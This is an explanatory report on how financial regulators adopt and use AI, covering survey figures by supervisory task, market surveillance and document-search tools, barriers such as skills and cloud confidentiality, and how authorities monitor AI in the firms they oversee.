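The Cambridge survey's maturity ratings measure only how far authorities think they have got with AI. To find out what authorities use it for, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance listed 28 regulatory tasks and asked them whether they had fully deployed AI for each one, were piloting or developing it, or expected to use it within three years.

Few authorities had fully deployed AI for any given task. Across all 28 tasks, the 130 authorities reported 126 full deployments and 295 pilots or projects in development, an average of about one deployed use and just over two unfinished ones per authority.

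### The 28 tasks

The last column of this table combines full deployment with pilots. It uses the centre's counts, so a few figures differ from the printed ones by a percentage point.

| Function | Task | Fully deployed | Pilot or development | Authorities counted | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Market surveillance and misconduct detection | 7 | 16 | 74 | 31% |
| Supervision | Anti-money-laundering supervision | 8 | 13 | 78 | 27% |
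| Supervision | Financial conduct and consumer protection | 7 | 19 | 105 | 25% |
| Supervision | Supervision and inspection processes | 5 | 21 | 108 | 24% |
| Supervision | Monitoring of firms' marketing | 9 | 13 | 98 | 22% |
| Supervision | Automation of regulatory reporting | 5 | 19 | 110 | 22% |
| Supervision | Complaints handling | 8 | 13 | 103 | 20% |
| Supervision | Cyber risk and operational resilience | 3 | 17 | 106 | 19% |
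| Supervision | Payments monitoring and transaction screening | 8 | 9 | 99 | 17% |
| Supervision | Solvency and liquidity risk | 5 | 10 | 89 | 17% |
| Supervision | Evidence collection | 6 | 10 | 102 | 16% |
| Supervision | Sanctions monitoring | 4 | 7 | 103 | 11% |
| Licensing | Fit and proper checks | 7 | 10 | 110 | 15% |
| Licensing | Application screening | 4 | 12 | 112 | 14% |
| Licensing | Transparency of ownership | 7 | 8 | 106 | 14% |
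| Licensing | Cross-entity checking | 5 | 9 | 106 | 13% |
| Licensing | Product or service approvals | 0 | 9 | 103 | 9% |
| Licensing | Financial soundness of shareholders | 2 | 5 | 104 | 7% |
| Rule-making | Consultation analysis and drafting | 1 | 3 | 22 | 18% |
| Rule-making | Horizon scanning for new risks | 1 | 3 | 23 | 17% |
| Rule-making | International harmonisation | 0 | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Rule-making | Drafting of rules | 1 | 2 | 23 | 13% |
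| Financial stability | Systemic risk monitoring | 4 | 17 | 107 | 20% |
| Financial stability | Impact assessments and scenario modelling | 5 | 11 | 105 | 15% |
| Financial stability | Scenario generation and forecasting | 5 | 10 | 103 | 15% |
| Financial stability | Cross-sector and market surveillance | 2 | 12 | 102 | 14% |
| Financial stability | Stress testing of the financial system | 4 | 9 | 98 | 13% |
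| Financial stability | Identifying systemically important firms | 3 | 5 | 96 | 8% |

Of 74 authorities, 23 (31%) were using, piloting or developing AI for market surveillance, but only seven (9%) had fully deployed it. Four had fully deployed AI for systemic risk monitoring, which looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, and 17 were still piloting or developing it. No task had more than nine full deployments. The counts don't show how many authorities appear under more than one task, so the number with at least one fully deployed system could be as low as nine or much higher.

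The number of authorities counted varies because the centre excluded "not applicable" answers. This is sensible, since a central bank with no role in stock markets has no reason to monitor share trading. But it also puts market surveillance at the top of the list, even though 23 authorities (18% of all 130) were using or piloting AI for it, compared with 26 each for consumer protection and inspections. Some authorities may also have ticked "not applicable" for tasks they do perform because they thought AI unsuitable, which would make the published shares too high.

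Adding up the tasks in each function gives a rough ranking. Authorities were using or piloting AI in 21% of applicable cases in supervision, 16% in rule-making, 14% in financial stability and 12% in licensing. They had fully deployed it in 6% of cases in supervision and between 3% and 4% in each of the other functions.

The rule-making figures deserve little weight, because they come from only 20 to 23 authorities. Many respondents probably never saw or answered these questions, since most financial authorities write rules or help to write them, and over 100 of them are unlikely to have found these tasks "not applicable". The centre doesn't explain the small numbers. It highlights that rule-making has the highest expected growth, but the 30% who plan to use AI for horizon scanning within three years amount to seven authorities.

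### Detecting suspicious trading

Market surveillance is one of the older uses of machine learning in supervision. A typical target is a "pump and dump", in which traders buy a cheap share, spread false good news about it and sell once other people have pushed up the price. A system for finding such schemes works roughly as follows:

1. The authority collects records of orders and trades from exchanges, along with information about who placed them. It may add posts from social media.
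2. Software calculates measures for each share and trader, such as how far the day's volume exceeds its usual level, or how much one account bought just before the price jumped.
3. A model scores how suspicious the combination looks. If the authority has enough proven cases, it can train the model to recognise similar ones. Otherwise the model looks for departures from normal trading.
4. The system sends the highest-scoring cases to analysts as alerts.
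5. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a company announcement, and may ask a broker for records.
6. Officials decide whether to open a case. They then have to prove it with evidence, because a high score only shows that trading was unusual.

Supervisors can apply similar methods to payments to look for money laundering, or to banks' reports to choose which banks to inspect.

False alarms are a serious problem even for an accurate model, because most trading is honest. Suppose a model checks 100,000 trading patterns, of which 100 involve manipulation. It catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest patterns. Analysts then receive 90 genuine alerts and 999 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts are genuine. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more manipulation.

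Missed cases are harder to measure because nobody investigates trading that never triggers an alert. An authority may learn of a missed case only from a complaint or a whistleblower. A model trained on old schemes is especially likely to miss a new kind.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which did not take part in the Cambridge survey, has used an in-house AI tool called Sudarshan since 2021. Chakraborty and Bhatia report in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud* that SEBI analysts use AI to search share volumes, derivative positions and the identifiers of trading algorithms, and to match social media tips against trading. In 2026, SEBI took action against a unit of JPMorgan six days after SEBI's systems flagged activity in a new closing auction. An alert from AI and machine-learning tools was one of the reasons for the case.

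SEBI lifted its trading ban after impounding the alleged illegal gains, and its investigation continued. The case shows that an authority can act quickly on an alert, but it doesn't yet show that the alert was right. The details also come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. SEBI's team of engineers and analysts grew from about 20 to more than 200 in five years, so AI alone doesn't explain the speed.

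American authorities, also missing from the survey, are working on similar tools. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that Michael Selig, chair of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, discussed the agency's own use of AI at an event in Washington in October 2026. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communication. These accounts give no error rates, so readers cannot compare the tools' accuracy.

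Eight of the 78 authorities in the Cambridge survey had fully deployed AI for anti-money-laundering work. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a University of Cambridge group that studies supervisory technology, describes another survey in this area, tied to the European Union's new rules, which found that nearly half of the tools it identified were already in production. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the European survey counted tools rather than authorities, some of those tools may contain no AI, and authorities with no tools do not lower its figure.

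### Searching and summarising documents

Supervisors read inspection reports, board minutes, auditors' letters and thousands of pages of regulations. A large language model, which is a generative AI model for text, can help them find and condense this material. Many authorities combine the model with a search system, a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software converts the documents, including scanned pages, into text and divides them into short passages.
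2. A second program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. A supervisor asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a bank has fixed the weaknesses found at its last inspection.
4. The system converts the question into numbers in the same way and finds the passages closest to it.
5. The language model writes an answer based on those passages and adds references to them.
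6. The supervisor opens the references, checks the answer and decides what to do about the bank.

*Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) describes how authorities are building on this method. One developed a tool for the annual compliance reports that auditors prepare on payment companies, which arrive in formats ranging from scanned pages to presentation slides. The tool extracts the text, summarises it by topic and grades each company's compliance, and supervisors use the results to choose which companies to examine. Another authority is developing a tool for recovery plans, in which large banks explain how they would restore their finances after severe losses. The tool checks whether each plan contains the required elements, gives reasons for its findings and marks points for review by supervisors, who make the final assessment.

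These tools can invent content, such as a rule that doesn't exist or a finding that no inspector made. Giving the model real passages to work from reduces the risk, but the model can still misread them or fill a gap with a guess. The search step can also miss a passage, such as the one about a bank's worst loans, and the model may then write a fluent and accurate summary that leaves it out.

Citations help supervisors catch invented content, because they can look up each claim, but don't help them find omissions. Citations also show which documents the model was given but not how much each one affected its answer, so Prenio is too generous in suggesting that one authority's chatbot avoids the "black-box" problem by citing its sources. Wrongly grading a company "compliant" could do more harm than an obvious mistake, because supervisors might then leave the company out of their next round of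 examinations.

The authorities in Prenio's survey said their main difficulties in bringing generative AI into supervision were inaccurate information and user acceptance. Most of those with a working tool let supervisors choose whether to use it. Only one had a tool that staff had to use to complete a supervisory process.

Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, and France's banking and insurance supervisor are also absent from the Cambridge survey, but both have AI tools. The Bundesbank's RegBot answers supervisors' questions from unstructured documents and shows the source of each answer, according to GFTN's *GenAI in Action*. The French supervisor has built Veridic, which combines text recognition with older machine learning. Fernández and colleagues explain that it extracts the features of life insurance products from their information documents and ranks the products by complexity,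 which helps supervisors decide where to look first.

The clearest measured result comes from CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, which took part in the survey. With the University of Trento, it developed a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in the documents for green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. Fernández and colleagues report that the tool cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes, but they don't say how many misleading claims it missed or how many honest ones it flagged. A supervisor would need both figures to know whether the faster analysis was as good as the slower one.

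Britain's FCA is considering a similar division of labour for individual cases. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) describes a draft speech in which Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, suggested that AI could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgements.

### Why licensing and stress testing show little use

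Only 16 of 112 authorities were using or piloting AI to screen licence applications, and four of those had fully deployed it. Licensing might look like an easy place to start, since applicants submit standard forms and authorities check them against published criteria.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance offers two explanations. Once an applicant meets basic requirements such as minimum capital, most of the decision depends on judgement, so it is hard to give a model clear examples of good and bad applications. Authorities also need to explain why they refuse a licence, and the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain.

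The shortage of data on failed applications probably adds to the difficulty. Many authorities decide few applications a year, and weak applicants may withdraw before a formal refusal.

These are good reasons not to let a model decide who gets a licence, but weaker reasons not to use AI for paperwork, such as checking whether a document is missing or whether two forms name different owners. SEBI uses machine learning for a comparable task, reviewing initial public offerings, in which companies first sell shares to the public. Chakraborty and Bhatia report that it has made parts of that review up to 70% faster.

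Licensing can be digital even where authorities make little use of AI. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that authorities in emerging economies lead in using supervisory technology for licensing. An online portal that collects applications and tracks their progress saves a lot of work without any AI, and for an authority with few applications it may be enough.

In a stress test, an authority imagines a severe recession or market crash and estimates how much each bank would lose and whether it would have enough capital left. Thirteen of 98 authorities were using or piloting AI for stress tests of the whole financial system. The centre gives no specific reason for the low figure, but there are some possible reasons. Severe crises are rare, so a model has few to learn from, and stress tests are meant to explore conditions unlike those of recent years. A bank has a strong reason to challenge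 results that affect how much capital it must hold, and the authority must be able to explain each step. Authorities also have well-established economic models for this work.

The centre sees more potential for AI than current use suggests. Citing the Bank for International Settlements, it argues that AI could find early warnings in large datasets and help design more realistic crisis scenarios. This fits the higher figure for systemic risk monitoring (20%). An early warning only prompts an analyst to look more closely, so a mistake wastes some of the analyst's time, whereas a mistake in a stress test could leave a bank with too little capital. This also helps explain why market surveillance tops the list, since an alert there also only starts an investigation.

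### Other surveys of authorities

Several other organisations have asked authorities about their own use of AI, with results ranging from 2% to 89%. The highest figure comes from the SEACEN Centre (2026), a research and training body for central banks in Asia. In *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), by the central banking think tank OMFIF, 61% of central banks said AI did not yet support their operations in any meaningful way. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison, using a survey run for the Irving Fisher Committee, a group concerned with central bank statistics.

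| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEACEN Centre | Central banks in its region | Adoption of AI | 89% |
| Araujo and colleagues | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | Any use of generative AI | 88% |
| Central Banking | 35 supervisory authorities | Any use of AI in supervision | 74% |
| OMFIF | Central banks | Meaningful support from AI | 39% at most |
| Prenio | 42 authorities | Generative AI in use for supervision | 29% |
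| Araujo and colleagues | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | Several AI uses in production | 25% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 authorities | Self-rating of "scaling" or "transforming" | 19% |
| Fernández and colleagues | 148 authorities | At least limited deployment of generative AI | 18% |
| Fernández and colleagues | 148 authorities | Sustained deployment of generative AI | 2% |

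Most of the variation comes from what each survey counted. The table lists the central banks in the Irving Fisher Committee's survey twice, at 88% for any use of generative AI and 25% for several AI uses in production. World Bank staff describe the same pattern in emerging economies in a summary that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance printed with its results. Staff at financial authorities in those economies widely used generative AI for drafting and summarising, but in mid-2025 only a limited number of authorities appeared to use AI for core supervisory tasks, all at an early stage.

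"Several AI uses in production" is the closest match to advanced adoption in the Cambridge survey, and the 25% supports the Cambridge figure. With 60 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 37%, so the two results are compatible. However, Araujo and colleagues describe the 25% as a share of AI uses in their text but as a share of respondents in the note to their chart. They collected responses between September and November 2024, about a year before the Cambridge survey, and nearly half of their respondents were European.

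Their results also suggest that the 20% overstates how much authorities use AI in supervision. The most common uses among the central banks they studied were economic modelling and analysing sentiment in text (32% of reported uses), followed by searching for or generating information (30%) and work on data (22%). Projects in prudential supervision, which concerns firms' financial soundness, lagged behind expectations. The Cambridge list of 28 tasks leaves out economic research and statistics, although 60 of the 130 authorities in the survey are central banks. A central bank could accurately call itself "scaling" because its economists and statisticians use AI every day, even if its bank supervisors do not.

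Prenio asked specifically about generative AI in supervision. Of the 42 authorities that replied between January and March 2025, 12 were using it and another 20 were experimenting with it or developing it. All 42 belonged to a network for sharing experience of supervisory technology, so they were probably keener on such technology than most authorities. This may explain why Prenio found no marked difference between advanced and emerging economies, whereas the Cambridge survey found a large one.

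The study of 148 authorities that Fernández and colleagues cite had a broader sample and found lower adoption. Of those authorities, 36% said generative AI was not yet applicable to their work and another 30% were only beginning to explore it. In developing economies, 1.8% of supervisors had AI of any kind in widespread production, whereas 10% of authorities in emerging economies reported advanced adoption in the Cambridge survey. "Widespread production" is a stricter test than "scaling", but the difference suggests that some of the eight authorities that make up the 10% overstated their adoption.

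Fernández and colleagues report that GovSpace, an online platform, lists 390 tools for supervisors, of which 304 involve AI. They report that 61% of the AI tools are deployed, compared with 76% of the tools without AI. In the Cambridge survey, only 30% of the AI uses that authorities reported were fully deployed, with the rest in pilots or development. The GovSpace figure may be higher because catalogues tend to include successful projects that someone wanted to publicise, and because a tool can be deployed in one department without being fully deployed across an authority.

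OMFIF's result is harder to interpret. It comes from a survey series on public investors, so the central banks were probably thinking more about how they manage their reserves than about how they supervise firms.

Based on the surveys together, 20% is a plausible estimate of the share of authorities that use AI routinely for several purposes. Far more use it in some way. The Cambridge task list is a better guide to the use of finished AI systems in supervision itself, and the highest rate of full deployment for any task on it is about 10%.

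## Why authorities adopt AI more slowly

In its survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked authorities what made it hard to adopt AI, and they named obstacles such as training, infrastructure and the law. The centre's researchers also attribute authorities' slower adoption to weaker incentives, procurement rules and lower tolerance for risk, but they inferred these causes and published no survey answers about them.

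Respondents could choose several obstacles to their own organisation's adoption. The authorities' six most common answers were:

| Obstacle | Authorities | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI training for existing staff | 48% | 17% |
| AI talent | 47% | 41% |
| Data availability and quality | 46% | 40% |
| Technology and infrastructure | 45% | 28% |
| Regulatory and legal environment | 35% | 23% |
| Tools for responsible AI | 18% | Not published |

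An obstacle can help explain the adoption gap only if it holds authorities back more than firms. Training and infrastructure meet this condition most clearly. The difference for talent is small enough that it could be due to chance. Data problems also do not seem specific to authorities, since 49% of traditional financial institutions reported them.

These answers are officials' opinions about what slows them down. The centre doesn't say whether authorities that named an obstacle had adopted less AI than those that didn't. The centre's plans to offer training may also have encouraged officials to cite training.

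### Skills and pay

In a question about monitoring AI in the financial sector, rather than adopting it themselves, 75% of authorities in emerging economies reported limited internal expertise or resources, compared with 57% in advanced economies. This answer combined expertise with resources, so an authority with excellent specialists but too few of them could have chosen it, as could one with none. In emerging economies, 62% of authorities chose a narrower option, insufficient AI technical expertise, compared with 41% in advanced ones.

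The centre uses these answers to help explain why authorities in emerging economies have adopted less AI. This is plausible, because a data scientist who can question a bank's credit model can probably help build one. But monitoring mostly requires people who can ask firms the right questions, while adoption also requires engineers to connect a tool to the authority's databases and keep it running.

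The best evidence on recruitment comes from a World Bank study, *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*. Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 27 authorities in emerging economies, 17 of them African, for the G20 group of major economies. They also interviewed several of these authorities and a few in advanced economies. Some officials said that lower public salaries and a reputation for bureaucracy made it harder to hire technology specialists. The study gives no pay figures or vacancy rates, so it doesn't show how much lower pay affects hiring.

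In the survey, 41% of firms also struggle to find AI talent, which suggests that higher salaries alone would not solve the shortage. Authorities can recruit when they make it a priority, as India's securities regulator did when it built up its technology team. Most of the authorities that Boeddu and colleagues interviewed concentrated on training existing staff. Some placed data scientists in supervisory teams, where data scientists and supervisors could learn from each other, and some used secondments.

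A shortage of skills slows adoption even when an authority buys AI rather than building it. Nine of the 17 African authorities listed their inability to assess vendors' tools among their top five risks. Authorities also need skilled people to turn a promising trial into a dependable system. Brazil's central bank, one of the more experienced authorities, has run about 40 trials since 2018, and ten led to systems now in use.

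Training specialists isn't enough if supervisors don't use the tools those specialists build. Some authorities found that staff rarely used new AI tools that were optional and separate from their normal procedures. CGAP similarly argues that authorities need to change their processes and culture as well as their IT.

### Cloud services and confidential data

Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and storage over the internet. This is useful for AI because large models need expensive specialised chips. An authority that avoids the cloud has to buy and maintain these chips itself, or use smaller models.

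In the Cambridge survey, 56 of 123 authorities (46%) used no cloud provider, compared with 14% of firms and 17% of traditional institutions. Authorities were therefore less likely to use one than either fintechs or established banks and insurers. The centre calls a related chart "cloud providers for AI", so some of the 56 may use the cloud for other purposes, such as email.

Authorities were much less likely than firms to use OpenAI's models (48% against 76%), but almost as likely to use Meta's (17% against 20%) and more likely to use Microsoft's (26% against 18%). The centre's examples for Meta and Microsoft were Llama and Phi, which organisations can download and run on their own computers. That may be part of their appeal, although some respondents may have been thinking of the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Authorities were also more likely to use no foundation model (24%,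 against 5% of firms), but this does little to explain their slow adoption, because using a foundation model is itself a form of adoption.

Confidentiality is a good reason to keep a model in-house. Suppose a supervisor wants a summary of a file that names a struggling bank's worst borrowers and sets out what the authority will do if the bank runs short of cash. Using an outside service would mean sending the file to a company's data centre, possibly abroad, and the company might keep a copy. A leak could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Even without a leak, sending the file could break the secrecy rules that protect supervised firms and their customers.

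One authority in the World Bank study said it had been unable to fully explore generative AI because it didn't know where the cloud provider would store its data. Another feared that a provider's home government could force the provider to hand over information or cut off the service. Some pointed to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, which can conflict with an AI system's need to retain it.

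Authorities can work around some of these limits. Brazil's central bank had to update its rules before it could process data outside its own systems. Other authorities are sorting their data by sensitivity, so that staff know which files they can give to an AI tool. An authority can then keep the most sensitive files on its own machines and use commercial services for the rest. However, keeping data in one country can raise costs and make AI tools perform less well.

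Legal limits on using the cloud vary widely. In the World Bank survey, 37% of authorities called them a major or moderate barrier to using AI, and another 37% reported no such barriers. Boeddu and colleagues think authorities in advanced economies probably face stricter limits, because their data rules are typically tighter. If so, these limits can't explain why authorities in emerging economies are further behind.

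### Incentives, procurement and the law

The centre argues that competition pushes firms to turn AI into profit quickly. A lender that approves good loans in minutes can take customers from one that needs a week. An authority has no such rival, because banks can't easily switch to a supervisor with better software.

This is a reasonable inference, but competition can't be the whole explanation. Traditional institutions also compete for customers, yet their rate of advanced adoption is closer to authorities' than to fintechs'. Older systems and more complex organisations probably slow both authorities and traditional institutions. Authorities also don't find it unusually hard to show that AI is worth the money. Measuring its value was difficult for 63% of them, which is higher than the 55% for firms but lower than the 71% for traditional institutions.

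Procurement rules that few private firms face can slow authorities down. A public body usually has to describe what it wants, invite bids and justify its choice. This process works badly for AI tools because supervisors may not know what they need until they have tried a prototype. Boeddu and colleagues report that authorities find it hard to set criteria for these new kinds of purchases and to judge unfamiliar types of suppliers. The contracts and oversight also take time and money.

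Boeddu and colleagues suggest buying in stages, from prototype to pilot to wider use, which lets an authority test a tool before committing to one supplier. Adopting an AI feature inside software that an authority already uses can be quicker still, because it may not require a new tender. Neither the World Bank nor the Cambridge centre measured how long AI purchases take, so there is no good estimate of how much of the adoption gap procurement explains.

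The evidence on legal obstacles is better, as 35% of authorities reported them in the Cambridge survey. However, the survey's category, "regulatory and legal environment", could cover privacy, cloud or procurement rules as well as the duty to explain decisions.

That duty matters most when an authority uses its powers against someone. A bank that loses its licence can usually appeal to a court or tribunal, where the authority has to give reasons that a judge can examine. A high risk score from a model is not enough if nobody can explain what produced it. In the World Bank survey, 19 of 27 authorities included a lack of transparency among their top five risks from using AI in supervision, more than chose any other risk. The need to explain decisions is a strong reason for caution about AI in enforcement or licensing, but it hardly applies to a tool that searches a manual.

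### Data, systems and staff in emerging economies

The World Bank collected answers for its G20 study between 13 June and 25 July 2025. Only three of the 27 authorities (11%), none of them African, had adopted AI for core supervisory work. In the Cambridge survey, a similar share of authorities in emerging economies, 10%, reported advanced adoption.

Each authority could name up to five barriers to using AI in supervision. Boeddu and colleagues give totals for all 27 authorities and for the 17 African ones, and subtracting one from the other gives the figures for the remaining ten:

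| Barrier | African authorities (of 17) | Other authorities (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal skills | 12 | 6 |
| Connecting AI to existing systems | 10 | 4 |
| Data privacy and security | 9 | 9 |
| Training, testing and explaining models | 9 | 5 |
| Finding reliable suppliers | 9 | 2 |
| Access to high-quality data | 8 | 3 |

The groups of African and non-African authorities were both small, but they reported different problems. Nine of the ten authorities outside Africa were concerned about privacy and security, while African authorities more often lacked skills. Finding a reliable supplier was a common problem in Africa but rare elsewhere. African authorities may have fewer local suppliers, and they often lack specialists who can judge them.

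Fragmented data creates a lot of work before an AI project can begin. One department may keep banks' loan figures in spreadsheets, while another has inspection reports as scanned pages and a third stores complaints in a separate database. To build a model that predicts which banks will get into trouble, staff first have to convert these records into a usable form, correct errors and match the entries for each bank. Old systems make this harder because they were not built to exchange data with modern software.

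Some authorities have postponed AI trials until they have modernised their databases. Richer countries face this problem too. The European Central Bank began its digitalisation strategy in 2020 by building shared databases and document stores, before experimenting with AI on a large scale. Authorities with very outdated systems may find it cheaper to replace them than to adapt them.

AI is also harder to adopt in some kinds of supervision because they are new. The interviewed authorities generally used AI to support established processes that had reliable data. In many emerging economies, authorities have only recently begun to supervise how firms treat their customers, so they have fewer past cases and settled procedures for an AI tool to draw on.

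Difficulty retaining staff slows adoption further. When a data scientist leaves for a bank, the authority can lose someone who is hard to replace and who knows how its model works. Authorities without such people depend more on suppliers, and Boeddu and colleagues warn that these authorities may then be unable to update a model or switch suppliers.

### The Latin American figures

Authorities in Latin America and the Caribbean reported less advanced adoption than the rest of the Cambridge sample. Staff of the Inter-American Development Bank, in their commentary on the survey, compared them with a "global" group:

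| Stage | Latin America and the Caribbean | "Global" figure | All 130 authorities | The 98 outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited or not at all | 12% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Exploring or piloting | 85% | 70% | 73% | 69% |
| Scaling | 3% | 22% | 18% | 22% |

Apart from a one-point difference that rounding could explain, the "global" figures match the results for the 98 authorities outside Latin America, not those for all 130. The bank's staff almost certainly compared the region with the rest of the world. That comparison is sensible, but the "global" label makes the world as a whole look slightly more advanced than it was.

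Although the region's 3% is a single authority, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the survey's 23 "scaling" authorities were spread at random among the 130, the chance of one or none being in the region would be less than 1%. Brazil's central bank, which took part in the survey and has ten working systems, is an obvious candidate for the one authority.

The bank's staff attribute the slow progress to gaps in data, infrastructure and talent, and note that authorities in the region use cloud services and outside foundation models less than authorities elsewhere do. They also cite legal limits, because many supervisory models need details of individual loans or daily cash positions, which an authority can't demand if its legal powers cover only balance sheets and income statements.

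### Whether slower adoption is the right choice

Authorities have good reason to move more slowly than firms. A bank can't escape an authority that wrongly treats it as unsafe, the way customers can leave a bank with a poor chatbot. If many supervisors rely on the same tool, they may all miss the same danger. Inexperienced supervisors who rely on AI too early may also never learn to judge a bank for themselves, a concern that several authorities raised with the World Bank.

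Citizens also have reason to want caution. New tools let central banks infer things about people that no single dataset contains, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led initiative on digital trade. In many emerging economies, the rules on data protection and redress are still developing. One participant in OMFIF's survey of central banks said that "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people," as quoted in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*.

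Waiting can also save money. Authorities that once had to design their own tools can now buy generative AI ready-made, and Boeddu and colleagues found that skipping the design stage clearly appealed to them.

But waiting also has drawbacks. The same study found that authorities that had worked on AI for five or more years were better placed to use its newer forms, while those that had done little were behind again. An authority that waits can buy a better model later, but its staff will still need years to gain experience. The Bank for International Settlements has also urged authorities to "raise their game" as users of AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *BIS urges central banks to reconsider approach to AI* (2025).

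Doubts about AI's usefulness don't seem to be holding most authorities back. In the Cambridge survey, 97 of 124 authorities (78%) expected AI to be significant or transformative for their objectives by 2030. The share was higher in emerging economies (84%) than in advanced ones (68%), although authorities in emerging economies had adopted less AI.

The centre's wording leaves it unclear whether the 78% refers to authorities' own AI, firms' AI or both. Authorities also answered a separate question about their own use of AI. For each of the 14 objectives listed, more of them expected it to help than to cause difficulties. For consumer protection, 48 of 80 expected it to help and four expected it to be a challenge.

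An authority can believe all this and still reasonably wait, since 2030 was about four years away when the survey closed. But most authorities cited shortages of training, talent, data and infrastructure rather than a choice to wait, and 79% wanted more investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments. In the World Bank survey, only three of the 27 authorities thought the risks of AI in supervision outweighed its benefits. Officials may find it easier to admit to a small budget than to reluctance, so these answers probably understate caution, but they still suggest that lack of capacity matters more than caution.

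Authorities' past behaviour also suggests that a general dislike of new technology is not the reason they adopt AI more slowly. Central banks were early users of machine learning for statistics and research, according to BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025). Mistakes in that work are easier to correct than a wrong decision about a bank.

Caution therefore justifies keeping people in charge of licensing and enforcement decisions, but not putting off data cleanup or staff training, which take years and are useful even if an AI project fails. Delay may not keep AI out of an authority. Staff at 74% of the authorities in the World Bank survey already used generative AI, but only 26% of the authorities had a formal policy on its internal use. South Africa's two main financial authorities saw that their employees wanted to use such tools and might put confidential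 data into public ones, so they trained staff and provided approved tools, with limits on where sensitive data could go.

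## What authorities know about AI in the firms they oversee

Most authorities were not yet systematically collecting data on firms' adoption of AI when the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed them. Of the 119 that answered the question, 28 (24%) collected this data, 40 planned to start within two years, and 51 (43%) had no such plan.

### Data on adoption and on risks

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked authorities about eight kinds of data:

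| Subject | Collect now | Plan to within two years | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption levels and patterns | 28 (24%) | 40 (34%) | 51 (43%) |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 21 (18%) | 43 (37%) | 53 (45%) |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 18 (16%) | 48 (41%) | 50 (43%) |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 15 (13%) | 49 (43%) | 51 (44%) |
| Proxy indicators of AI adoption | 14 (12%) | 33 (28%) | 69 (59%) |
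| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 10 (9%) | 48 (42%) | 57 (50%) |
| Discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias | 6 (5%) | 41 (36%) | 67 (59%) |
| AI-driven market correlations | 6 (5%) | 43 (37%) | 66 (57%) |

Proxy indicators are indirect signs of adoption, such as job adverts for AI engineers. If every authority carried out its plans, 57% would have data on adoption but only 41% on bias by about the start of 2028.

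The shares are lowest for the subjects that are hardest to measure. A bank knows whether it uses AI, and with some work it can list its suppliers. But it sees only its own trades, so it can't tell whether its trading models tend to sell at the same time as other banks' models. An authority would have to combine data from many firms to find out.

Half of the authorities ranked bias among the top five risks of AI in finance, but only six collected data on it. Authorities that wanted this data would first have to get many firms to produce it, since 171 of the 263 firms that answered a question about bias (65%) did not monitor their models for it. A lender that doesn't record its customers' ethnicity, for instance, can't easily check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently.

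In the survey, 57% of authorities named attacks that use AI as a top risk, but only 13% gathered data on AI-related cyber risks and defences.

The 24% is an imperfect measure of what authorities know. An official whose colleagues discuss AI with every large bank but have no dataset could reasonably have answered "no". Some authorities may also leave data collection to another body in the same country. In Britain, for example, the Bank of England and the FCA share one survey. But authorities with an interest in AI were probably more likely to take part in the Cambridge survey, which would raise the figure.

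The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, has also found that authorities are at an early stage of monitoring AI. According to the Cambridge centre, the board urged them to agree formal metrics and fill gaps in their data, especially on market correlations, model risk and data governance. The metrics need to be things that firms can count. For model risk, an authority could ask how many AI models a firm uses for important decisions, and how many of those have been tested by someone other than the developer. For correlations, it could ask which trading firms use the same underlying model, then compare their trades on days when prices fell sharply.

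### How an authority can find out

If a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, its supervisor could learn about the model in several ways, and each would reveal something different.

A survey would show that the bank uses AI for lending and how autonomous the model is. Because other firms answer the same questions, the authority can compare firms and estimate totals. But the answers are self-reported and go out of date. The Bank of England and the FCA run their survey about every two years, and AI changes a lot in that time.

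Authorities could include a few questions about AI in firms' regular returns, every quarter or every year. Returns are compulsory, so authorities would get answers from firms that ignore voluntary surveys. The form would need to define AI clearly. If it doesn't specify whether a 20-year-old credit-scoring formula counts, one bank could report 300 systems and a similar bank could report 12.

An inspection is much more detailed than a survey. Examiners can read the test results for a bank's AI model, ask who approved it, and check a sample of rejected applications to see whether the stated reasons are correct. They can also discover that the bank's description of the model was wrong, which a survey can't show. However, inspections cover one firm at a time and take weeks of skilled work.

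An authority can learn from incident reports what has gone wrong, such as an update that made a model reject thousands of good applicants. The FCA said in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Legal 500. This will help only with failures that firms notice, so a model that overcharges some customers may never be reported.

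A supplier register lists the outside companies that a firm depends on. By combining many banks' registers, an authority can see how many banks would have trouble if one supplier failed. A register doesn't show how well a bank's AI models work, and it leaves out AI that the bank built itself.

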